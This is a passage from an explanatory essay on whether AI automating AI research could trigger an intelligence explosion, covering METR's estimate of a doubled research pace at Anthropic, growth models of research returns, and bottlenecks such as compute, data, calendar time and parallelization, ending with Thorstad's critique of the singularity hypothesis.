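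A controlled experiment would avoid self-reports, but it has become difficult to run. The usual design randomly assigns each task to be done with or without AI. When METR (2026) tried to repeat its trial, one developer admitted to holding back any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it, for fear of having to do it without AI. Such an experiment leaves out the tasks on which AI helps most, so it will tend to underestimate the gain.

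### The evidence that Anthropic withheld

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted evidence, which they did. METR warns that the public therefore has to trust its judgement far more than would be ideal.

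Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them risks "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

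The redactions make the objections to the benchmark analysis less damaging than they look, but also harder to resolve. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic let it publish. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. If so, refuting the benchmark analysis would leave most of METR's case unanswered, but outsiders can't judge how strong the rest is. METR adds that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to fit it together.

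So for an outsider, the finding is closer to expert testimony than to a reproducible result. There are reasons to give it weight. METR is not paid for the work, and the finding went against expectations. Greenblatt, who had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, now says he was seriously wrong. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked part of the analysis against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

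Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers, just under that limit, and concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration (Boston 25 News, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models of July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic declared it had met its threshold for a doubling of progress due to AI, though it based this on what it expects from future models.

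### Evidence of a smaller effect

The acceleration is much harder to find outside Anthropic. The best score on Epoch's public index, which covers released models from all developers, has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports an estimate that Mythos was on trend on the public index, although it looked like a leap on Anthropic's version. The small increase OpenAI found in its own models is consistent with this.

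METR and Epoch could both be right, either because a company that is catching up improves faster than the frontier, or because a public index leaves out the models that companies keep to themselves. If the second explanation is right, the public index should rise faster as Anthropic's recent internal models, or others as good, are released. If it doesn't, the first explanation will look more likely, and we can infer less about AI research in general from Anthropic's experience.

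The technology writer Ramez Naam is sceptical for a related reason. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, at a time when general measures of ability were still rising. Research tasks are the right thing to measure, because an explosion requires AI systems that get better at research in particular. But Naam's data come from one company's tasks, and progress can speed up without higher scores if researchers use the same quality of help far more widely.

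In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the research and rejected both results. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar. Two cases are a small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may judge a rival answer harshly. But the agents failed at the research rather than the programming, which matches what Anthropic reported in April, when it said the acceleration was in "engineering execution rather than research judgment".

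### What AI cannot yet do alone

In METR's interviews at Anthropic, staff likewise said that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people, and much less through contributions it makes entirely on its own. One researcher described finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". In that account, people still supply the ideas, and AI makes it easy to try them all. According to McCandlish's summary of METR's findings, AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

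Premise 1 is therefore not yet true, even at the company with the strongest evidence for it. AI takes part in nearly all of Anthropic's research work and leads about a quarter of it, but people still direct all of it. A doubled pace is also not an intelligence explosion. The measurements support the weaker claim that AI can noticeably speed up AI research long before it can do the research alone.

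METR expects the division of labour to shift, with signs that fully autonomous contributions by AI will soon play a larger role. Researchers told it of early examples in several parts of the training process. It saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but it is not confident of this, and its picture of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay of 30 November that no AI can develop the next model by itself today, though one might be able to before long. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* treats the essay with some scorn.

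## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades: the returns to research

The doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic could be the start of a runaway process or a one-time gain. Faster researchers find improvements sooner, but they also use up the easy ones sooner. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI adds research capacity faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. Most recent estimates of whether software alone could produce an intelligence explosion rely on economists' standard model of these two forces.

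### A laboratory with a fixed number of chips

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine a lab where AI systems do all the research and the number of chips never changes. The lab starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers.

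Suppose the next doubling takes six papers, three times as many as the last. Two researchers need three months to write them. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. The workforce doubles each time but the work triples, so progress slows down.

Now suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The two researchers need to write three papers, which takes them a month and a half, and the next doubling takes a little over a month. Progress speeds up even though ideas are still getting harder to find, because the work needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two. If it grew by more than that, progress would slow down.

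### The growth model

Chan and colleagues use a more general version of this model:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is effective research labour, the total research work that people and AI systems do.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much faster the software improves with more labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers improve the software twice as fast. If λ is below 1, the speed less than doubles, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

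The exponent β (beta) describes how fast new ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a workforce of constant size improves the software by the same percentage every month, however good the software already is. If β is 1, the same workforce adds the same absolute amount every month, so the percentage improvement shrinks as the software gets better.

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Under full automation it grows with the software. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Chan and colleagues write this as E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting kA in place of E gives

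dA/dt = A^(1−β) · (kA)^λ = k^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, or the proportional improvement per unit of time:

(dA/dt)/A = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

Only A changes on the right-hand side, so the outcome depends on the exponent λ − β. If it is positive, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and progress accelerates. If it is zero, software grows at a constant percentage rate. If it is negative, the growth rate falls as the software improves, and progress fades. The exponent is positive when the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort, exceeds 1.

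(Anyone who compares papers on this subject should check the notation, because Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. The two quantities pass 1 at the same point but otherwise differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, for example, the ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.3.)

The weakest step in the derivation is E = kA, the assumption that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A. It is fairly safe when better software makes an AI model cheaper to run. But software progress also makes models smarter, and applying the assumption there requires a judgment about how many ordinary researchers a smarter model is worth. Chan and colleagues assume the same proportionality in this case, but call it potentially questionable. It could err in either direction. They point out that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius, in which case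 E = kA understates the effect of smarter AI.

### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01 to estimate how fast a fully automated process might accelerate. These values are averages across three fields of AI research, based on estimates in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.

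The calculation assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, an estimate of how long software improvements currently take to halve the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. The second doubling takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. All nine take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what now takes a year takes about five weeks.

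The result depends heavily on the exponents. If λ − β were −0.2 instead of 0.39, each doubling would take about 15% longer than the last, and the same nine doublings would take more than six years.

| λ − β | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine | Pace afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 0.5 months | 17 months | 11 times the initial pace |
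| 0 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 40.5 months | Unchanged |
| −0.2 | 4.5 months | 7.8 months | 13.6 months | 75 months | 0.3 times the initial pace |

The total also scales directly with the length of the first doubling, which is uncertain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This means efficiency doubled about every nine months. If the first doubling takes nine months, the total rises from 17 months to about 34.

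On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace, but a fully automated laboratory would probably start faster. Chan and colleagues estimate that one frontier developer's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, while companies now employ thousands. Eth and Davidson guess that a workforce that large might cut the doubling time to a month or two before any further acceleration.

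Such a jump could make progress fast even when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson work out a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. They consider that roughly comparable to today's yearly progress from software, chips and spending combined. In a more extreme case, with r at 0.9 and a first doubling of three days, the first year brings about five years of progress at today's rate, and the second about one and a half. So even if r is below 1 and progress eventually slows, institutions might first have to cope with a very fast year.

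### Estimating r from human research

Nobody has a fully automated laboratory to measure, but r can be estimated from laboratories staffed by people, because the same equation describes them. Suppose software has improved and research effort has grown, each at a steady percentage rate. Then the growth in research effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software doubled twice each time research effort doubled, r would be 2.

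Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models. Their central estimates of r run from about 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, they assign a 90% probability to r being between 1.07 and 3.21. The equivalent ranges for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so the data in those fields fit both acceleration and fading.

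Eth and Davidson collected estimates of r from more fields. The estimates range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson argued for higher values because these studies mostly leave out improvements made after the main training run and gains that let models do things they couldn't do before. They suggest that correcting for each omission could plausibly double r, and their best guess is somewhere between 1 and 4. The direction of these corrections is reasonable, but their size is guesswork, and if they raised r from 1.4 to 4, they would account for most of the final value.

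The studies also overlap. Eth and Davidson's figure for computer vision comes from Epoch AI, which also published Ho and Whitfill's analysis. Eth and Davidson both co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, which takes its numbers from Ho and Whitfill. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent groups would be.

### A value of λ that looks too high

Economists who use this model usually assume that λ is at most 1, as Ord notes, because researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way. The average of 1.40 instead implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, so each researcher would become more productive as colleagues joined.

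That is possible, since a larger field lets people specialise and share tools. But it seems more likely that the paper counts miss something else that was growing. Computing power grew enormously over the same years, and Chan and colleagues point out that some software improvements depend on it. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. Ideas also came from neighbouring fields whose papers the counts leave out. An equation with labour as its only input will tend to attribute these gains to labour.

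The effect of a lower λ depends on whether β changes too. If β is 1.01 and λ is 1, then r is 0.99 and the acceleration disappears. But steady growth in the past is mainly evidence about the ratio of the two exponents, and much weaker evidence about either one alone. If the ratio of about 1.39 is right and λ is 1, β must be about 0.72. Progress then still accelerates, but it takes about 23 months to reach a tenfold pace. With the same ratio and a λ of 0.7, it takes about 32 months. An r above 1 therefore doesn't imply any particular timetable, and the 17-month figure depends on a value of λ that most economists would find surprising.

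Ho and Whitfill tried a second approach that avoids counting papers. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language-model software roughly tripled each year. In measuring research effort, they give computing about two-thirds of the weight, in line with its share of research spending, and staff the remaining third. Research effort then grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than software, so r is about 0.96. This approach has its own flaw, since OpenAI also benefits from research done elsewhere, which may have grown more slowly. They add that if computing deserves this much weight and the number of chips stays fixed, the effective r falls to a third of the estimate, which puts all their estimates below 1.

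They conclude that more statistical analysis of old data will not resolve the question. They would prefer experiments, such as randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and comparing how much software progress each group makes.

### Faster than exponential, without infinity

In Chan and colleagues' example, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 19 months. Taken literally, the model implies that the software would become infinitely good less than two months after progress reached its tenfold pace. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the model breaks down here, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast.

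Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* traces the infinity to the equation's assumption that feedback is instantaneous, so that every tiny improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In reality, developers have to build an improved system before it can help. If software doubles every two weeks but a new model takes three months to build, the doublings during those three months happen without help from the new model.

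Self-improvement that would make ability infinite in a continuous model can stay finite when it happens in separate generations. Suppose each generation takes three months, and each new system's ability exceeds its predecessor's by the square of the predecessor's ability. From a starting ability of 2, the next system reaches 2 + 4 = 6, the one after that 6 + 36 = 42, then 1,806, and by the end of the year more than three million. This is faster than any exponential growth, but ability remains finite because a year contains only four generations and each adds a finite amount. If the same rule applied continuously, ability would become infinite after about six weeks.

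With a fixed generation time, then, a vertical asymptote is impossible, however large the gains become. It can occur only if generations shorten towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period. Ord illustrates this with a model of Solomonoff's, in which the AI researchers who design faster computers also run on them. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the generation times instead fell to a half, a third, a quarter of the first, and so on, their total would grow without limit and there would be no vertical asymptote.

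Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers can bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it more plausible that an explosion would go through phases. Growth would be faster than exponential while AI shortened the generation time. Once that time could get no shorter, growth would be exponential but still very fast, and later it would level off as software approached some limit.

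This result offers little reassurance about speed, and Ord doesn't claim that it does. A process that ran ten times as fast as human research, with no further acceleration, would still deliver a decade of progress every year. The result matters more for measurement. An r above 1 over some stretch of progress is only limited evidence for an explosion, because the returns can change later. The generation time can also change, and Ord suggests that governments might require frontier developers to report it.

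### Why the loop can be too weak today

If r is above 1, progress would sustain its own acceleration under full automation. Today people still do part of the work, so doubling the quality of the software doesn't double the research workforce. With Chan and colleagues' exponents, progress would sustain its own acceleration only if a 1% improvement in software added at least 0.72% to effective research labour, compared with the 1% it would add under full automation. So even if r is well above 1, the feedback could still be too weak to sustain acceleration while people do part of the work.

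Cunningham and eight other economists estimated the current strength of the loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further algorithms faster. Their model expresses each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%, and multiplies the two. It then adds a term for how the stock of existing algorithms affects the difficulty of finding new ones. If the total exceeds 1, the acceleration is self-sustaining.

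Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop would sustain itself only if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual figure at around 9%, based on the gains that engineers reported after coding agents appeared. The public index has recently risen by about 14 points a year. Over a rise of that size, research productivity would grow a little over threefold at 9% a point and about sevenfold at 15%. On these numbers the loop was not self-sustaining, although they see ample evidence that it has been getting stronger.

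This is the most direct estimate available, but it is rough. In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists describe the calibration as "very loose" and meant as a first draft, and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. The 9% depends on engineers' reports of their own productivity, which people have misjudged before. The paper also appeared before METR's assessment of Anthropic. If AI really had doubled the pace there by October, the loop may have been stronger than the calibration suggests.

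A visible speed-up doesn't show whether AI self-improvement can sustain itself, either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the self-improvement loop with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to enough further improvement to more than offset the growing difficulty. The number can rise above 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. Progress can also be rapid while it is below 1, for instance because companies are spending more.

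Economists also disagree about how much weight to give the history of other industries. Cunningham and colleagues note that in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. This is good evidence that ideas get harder to find, but the standard model already includes that effect as β, and it needn't be decisive. In computer hardware, r was far above 1 even though ideas got harder to find. Davidson estimated that the price of computing power halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, though he and Eth warn that this may be too high.

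Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, accepts that AI will bring large and accelerating change. But in Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, he expects less economic growth than Silicon Valley predicts, because slow steps such as clinical trials will limit growth. His argument is about the wider economy, so it is compatible with rapid acceleration inside AI companies.

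### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the Anthropic assessment, drew a much more dramatic conclusion from it the day after it came out. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by far more.

Capabilities grow through better software and more computing power for training. If each used to supply half the growth and only software has sped up, software progress must be three times as fast to double the overall rate of growth. Cotra allows for two to three times. Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have become four to nine times as effective. Cotra raises this estimate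 to about ten because several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas. She stresses that the estimate is very uncertain, and compares the tenfold increase to researchers living ten days for every day that passes outside.

She notes that this is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff reported, but Kwa guessed only about 2.5-fold. At least one of these estimates must be badly wrong. If Kwa is right, Cotra's assumptions imply that either Anthropic's pace has not doubled or AI accounts for less of the increase than METR thinks.

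Getting from there to superintelligence requires one more assumption, which Cotra states in her subtitle: "If acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Compounding means faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research by a still larger factor, and so on. A single doubling, even one due entirely to AI, doesn't show that acceleration is compounding.

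Cotra's own argument explains why it might not. Leaving computing power aside, suppose a company kept up a steady pace of progress by doubling its research staff every year. To sustain twice that pace, its effective labour must quadruple every year, because it uses up ideas twice as fast. If hiring still only doubles the staff, AI's contribution per person must also double every year to maintain the faster pace. For progress to accelerate further, AI's contribution must grow faster still. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that this condition was not yet met.

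The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the measured speed-up is real. Even if it is, he argues in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, fast gains in mathematics and coding might not carry over to most other work. Self-improvement could still continue, because AI could speed up AI research without being much good at other jobs. But that would take progress in all the skills that AI research requires, including the judgement that Anthropic's models still lacked in the spring.

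Cotra's extrapolation is easier to check than most claims about intelligence explosions. If the acceleration is compounding, Anthropic's pace should rise well above double within months. If the pace is still about double in mid-2027, and the company has not deliberately slowed down, the assumption of compounding was wrong.

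## What could stop the loop, and doubts about the idea itself

The growth equation has only one input, research labour. A real laboratory also needs chips and data, may have tasks that AI can't do, and has to wait for experiments and training runs to finish. Any of these could hold progress back even if r, as estimated from past research, is well above 1.

### Chips for experiments

If automation gave a laboratory a hundred times as many researchers but no extra chips, the new researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Or they might get much more out of the same chips by designing experiments more carefully and discarding weak ideas before testing them.

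Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, the shortage puts a ceiling on research. Suppose labour and chips matter equally at the start. With σ at 2, a hundred times as much labour raises research effort about thirtyfold. With σ at 0.5, it doesn't quite double research effort, and no amount of labour could more than double it.

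Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how σ affects the feedback loop. If σ is above 1, software progress accelerates when r exceeds 1, which is the usual condition. If σ is below 1, it accelerates indefinitely only if ideas get *easier* to find as software improves. They find that implausible, since human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

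Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies responded to prices. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If chips substitute well for researchers, companies should have shifted heavily towards chips. The data were 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, well within the range that permits an explosion.

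But the baseline treats a unit of computing power as equally useful for research whatever the size of the models. If researchers must test an idea on a nearly frontier-sized model to learn whether it works on the largest ones, each useful experiment needs more computing power as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis using the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run instead of its raw computing power, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments grows too.

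So the answer depends on whether experiments must grow with the largest models. If they must, better software alone doesn't solve the problem, because an efficiency gain that lets experiments use less compute also lets the company train a larger final model, and the experiments then have to grow to match it.

The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no year-by-year figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, so the data contain no real variation in the quantity that matters most. They concede that the frontier estimate "could be badly wrong". The baseline estimate of 2.58 is also less secure than it looks. They describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but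 σ drops to 0.89, slightly below the threshold, in a check that calculates the price of computing differently.

The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that small experiments can stand in for large ones. Researchers already use scaling laws, formulas fitted to small training runs, to predict how well larger models will perform. If a test at a thousandth of the frontier scale were good enough, a company could run a thousand times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed multiple like this raises the ceiling only once, but AI systems that kept getting better at extrapolating from small tests would keep raising it. Chan and colleagues think further research could plausibly improve extrapolation, and add that some algorithmic progress needs no experiments at all. But small tests would have understated the transformer's advantage, which grows with scale.

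Running AI researchers also takes computing power, which Cunningham and colleagues treat as a separate input from the computing used for experiments and for training. If a laboratory has a fixed stock of chips, running more AI researchers leaves less computing power for their experiments.

AI research also seems to depend on equipment more than most research does. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite American data in which labour makes up about 70% of research and development spending across the economy. In the OpenAI figures that Ho and Whitfill used, staff made up only about a third. Evidence from other industries may therefore understate how much a fixed stock of chips would slow AI research.

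The stock of chips need not stay fixed. Forethought gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, the chip technology loop about 65%, and the chip production loop about 80%. These odds are very rough, but if they are close to right, a shortage of chips is more likely to delay an explosion than to prevent one. The delay matters because building factories takes years, which institutions could use to prepare.

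### Data and checkable feedback

Language models acquired most of their knowledge from human-written text. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Human demonstrations may also become less useful, since people will struggle to show a superhuman system how to do better.

In mathematics and programming, developers have partly got around this through post-training, where the model learns from its own successful attempts. This only works if there is a quick, cheap way to tell success from failure. A program can check a formal proof or run code in seconds. In biology, the answer may depend on cells that take weeks to grow or on a clinical trial that takes years, and even then the result may be ambiguous.

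Chan and colleagues put AI research on the favourable side, because AI agents can change a training method, run it and see whether the result improved. This seems right for much of the engineering, but checking whether an improvement survives at full scale is slower and more expensive. At that scale, a shortage of chips limits how much data researchers can collect. Researchers also can't use a quick test to find out which line of research will still look worthwhile in a year.

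An intelligence explosion could happen only in the fields where AI can check its own work, with much slower progress elsewhere. That would weaken Good's conclusion about machines that surpass people in *all* intellectual activities, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the loop.

### Tasks that AI can't do

Research can be held back by even a small share of tasks that still need people. Suppose AI does 90% of research tasks instantly, people move all their time to the other 10%, and every task is indispensable. Research then goes ten times as fast as before, and adding more AI workers can't speed it up further. If people are needed for only 1% of tasks, the limit is a hundred times as fast.

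So it matters how quickly the human share shrinks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better software. It can reduce the compute needed to run AI researchers, or it can let them take over tasks that only people could do before. When people are the bottleneck, the first effect mostly adds to work that is already plentiful, and only the second raises the limit. In the simple example above, if each doubling of software quality halved the human share, the limit would double each time, and the feedback would be as strong as under full automation. If it took four doublings to halve the human share, the feedback would be only a quarter as strong, and with the values of r estimated so far, progress would fade.

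Nobody has measured how fast the share of research tasks that AI doesn't do is shrinking. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, proposes measuring it in each field, along with how productive AI is at the tasks it does and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. A company could report that AI does 95% of its research tasks and still be close to the limit set by the other 5%.

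The remainder most likely consists of tasks that require judgement. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers. Fifteen of them distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. A PhD student among them argued that many ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while models tend to learn what is typical. Two others thought that producing ideas was easy but telling good ones from bad was hard. If they are right, this bottleneck is closely related to the lack of quick feedback, which makes it hard to train AI to choose good ideas.

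Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, offer a reason why tasks that resist automation might not stop the loop. They model research as a network of fields that improve one another's tools. For example, better software helps engineers design better chips, which in turn help researchers develop software. There is also an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

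A network of research fields can accelerate even when none of them would alone. Suppose progress in software offsets only 70% of the growing difficulty of finding new software ideas, and the same is true of chips. Each field would slow down by itself. But if progress in each also offsets 40% of the growing difficulty in the other, together they offset 110% of the difficulty in each field, and both speed up.

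In a simple simulation, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and automate just 5% of research in other sectors. Growth becomes infinite within six years, which in practice means extremely fast growth before the model breaks down. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if automation spreads quickly enough, but sceptics doubt that it can. Davidson and Korinek also co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, which relies on this work for its claim that bottleneck tasks need not prevent an explosion. Because the model includes hardware, the result doesn't show that software alone would be enough.

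### Steps that take calendar time

Some delays remain even with unlimited researchers and chips. If a project needs ten week-long experiments, and each depends on the result of the one before, the project takes ten weeks. More chips let a laboratory run more such projects at once, but they don't shorten any of them.

The longest delay of this kind is the training run, which takes three months or more. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much training runs would limit an explosion, and suggest two ways around them. Developers could keep improving one model through post-training, or use more efficient training to reach a given level of ability sooner. With a fixed number of chips, a developer could use an eightfold gain in efficiency either to produce the same model in under two weeks or to spend the full three months training a much better one. A laboratory trying to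 complete the loop as fast as possible might therefore choose smaller, more frequent improvements. Nobody knows how short Ord's generation time could become.

Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, generalises the point in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026). He observes that the standard growth models let research go arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work on it at once. He asks the reader to imagine engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

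They are limited by what Trammell calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let many researchers usefully work at the same time. An accurate simulator of the factory would be one example, because engineers could test many changes at once. For AI research, he mentions Anthropic's teams of agents, which let one project use more computing power.

The outcome depends on how fast such tools improve. If they keep up with the growing number of AI researchers, the conventional model is right. If they fall somewhat behind, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If they improve just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion, but he argues that the usual evidence can't establish whether or when it will,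 so a figure like Chan and colleagues' 17 months leaves out something important. Chan and colleagues cite his work when they warn that their model may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labour.

AI systems that do research may be much easier to coordinate than human researchers. A new copy can start with everything its predecessor knew, whereas a new employee needs months of training. Copies can read one another's experiment logs, and presumably none will leave to found a rival company. Trammell expects these advantages to bring a large but limited one-time increase in how many can work together. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. He remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

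Experiments could show how tight this bottleneck is, but Trammell warns that they would need careful design to separate the diminishing returns to more agents working at once from the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same fixed period to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model as cheaply as possible. The results would show at what group size additional agents start to duplicate one another's work, and whether better coordination tools change that size.

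### Thorstad's case against the singularity

The bottlenecks are practical obstacles, but some philosophers doubt the idea itself. The most thorough critique is *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) by David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University. He disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. That claim is much stronger than the claim that AI will compress years of progress into months, so some of his arguments could succeed against Good but do little to weaken Chan and colleagues' case.

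Thorstad offers five reasons for scepticism: the difficulty of finding new ideas, bottlenecks, physical limits, how slowly intelligence grows as its inputs increase, and the burden of proof.

He argues that sustained, accelerating growth over many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary prediction that needs correspondingly strong evidence, since most things that grow quickly stop doing so. That is a reasonable starting point, but accelerating growth has one large precedent. The economist Michael Kremer (1993) found that for most of history the world's population grew faster the larger it was, as one would expect if more people have more ideas and better technology feeds more people. The pattern broke down in the twentieth century, when richer families began to have fewer children. Automated research would restore the link between better technology and a larger population, in this case of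 AI researchers, because better software immediately allows more of them to run. The precedent makes acceleration less extraordinary, though it took thousands of years and then ended.

Thorstad points to physical limits on hardware, as transistors are approaching the size of atoms and heat is increasingly hard to remove. This counts most against an explosion that relies on ever better chips. A software explosion needs only room for better algorithms, and the limits on those are much less clear. Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1 as progress approaches physical and computational limits, but say nobody knows how far away those limits are. The urgency of coordination depends less on where the limits are than on how quickly progress reaches them.

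Thorstad's last and more original reason is that intelligence may grow only linearly even if the inputs to AI grow exponentially. He draws on Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), who found that steady improvements in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration required exponentially more computing power. Recent AI fits this pattern. Effective compute has been rising roughly tenfold a year, while the best score on Epoch's public index has risen steadily by about 14 points a year.

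But whether progress looks like a straight line depends on the scale. In chess, each additional 400 rating points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Neither scale is the true one, and the same applies to points on a capability index. The loop depends on how much additional research each improvement in AI brings, whatever units we use to measure intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the gain in research productivity per index point and found it too small for self-sustaining acceleration at the time. Their result supports Thorstad's scepticism about the present better than the straight lines do, but the gain per point can change.

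### Chalmers and the missing premise

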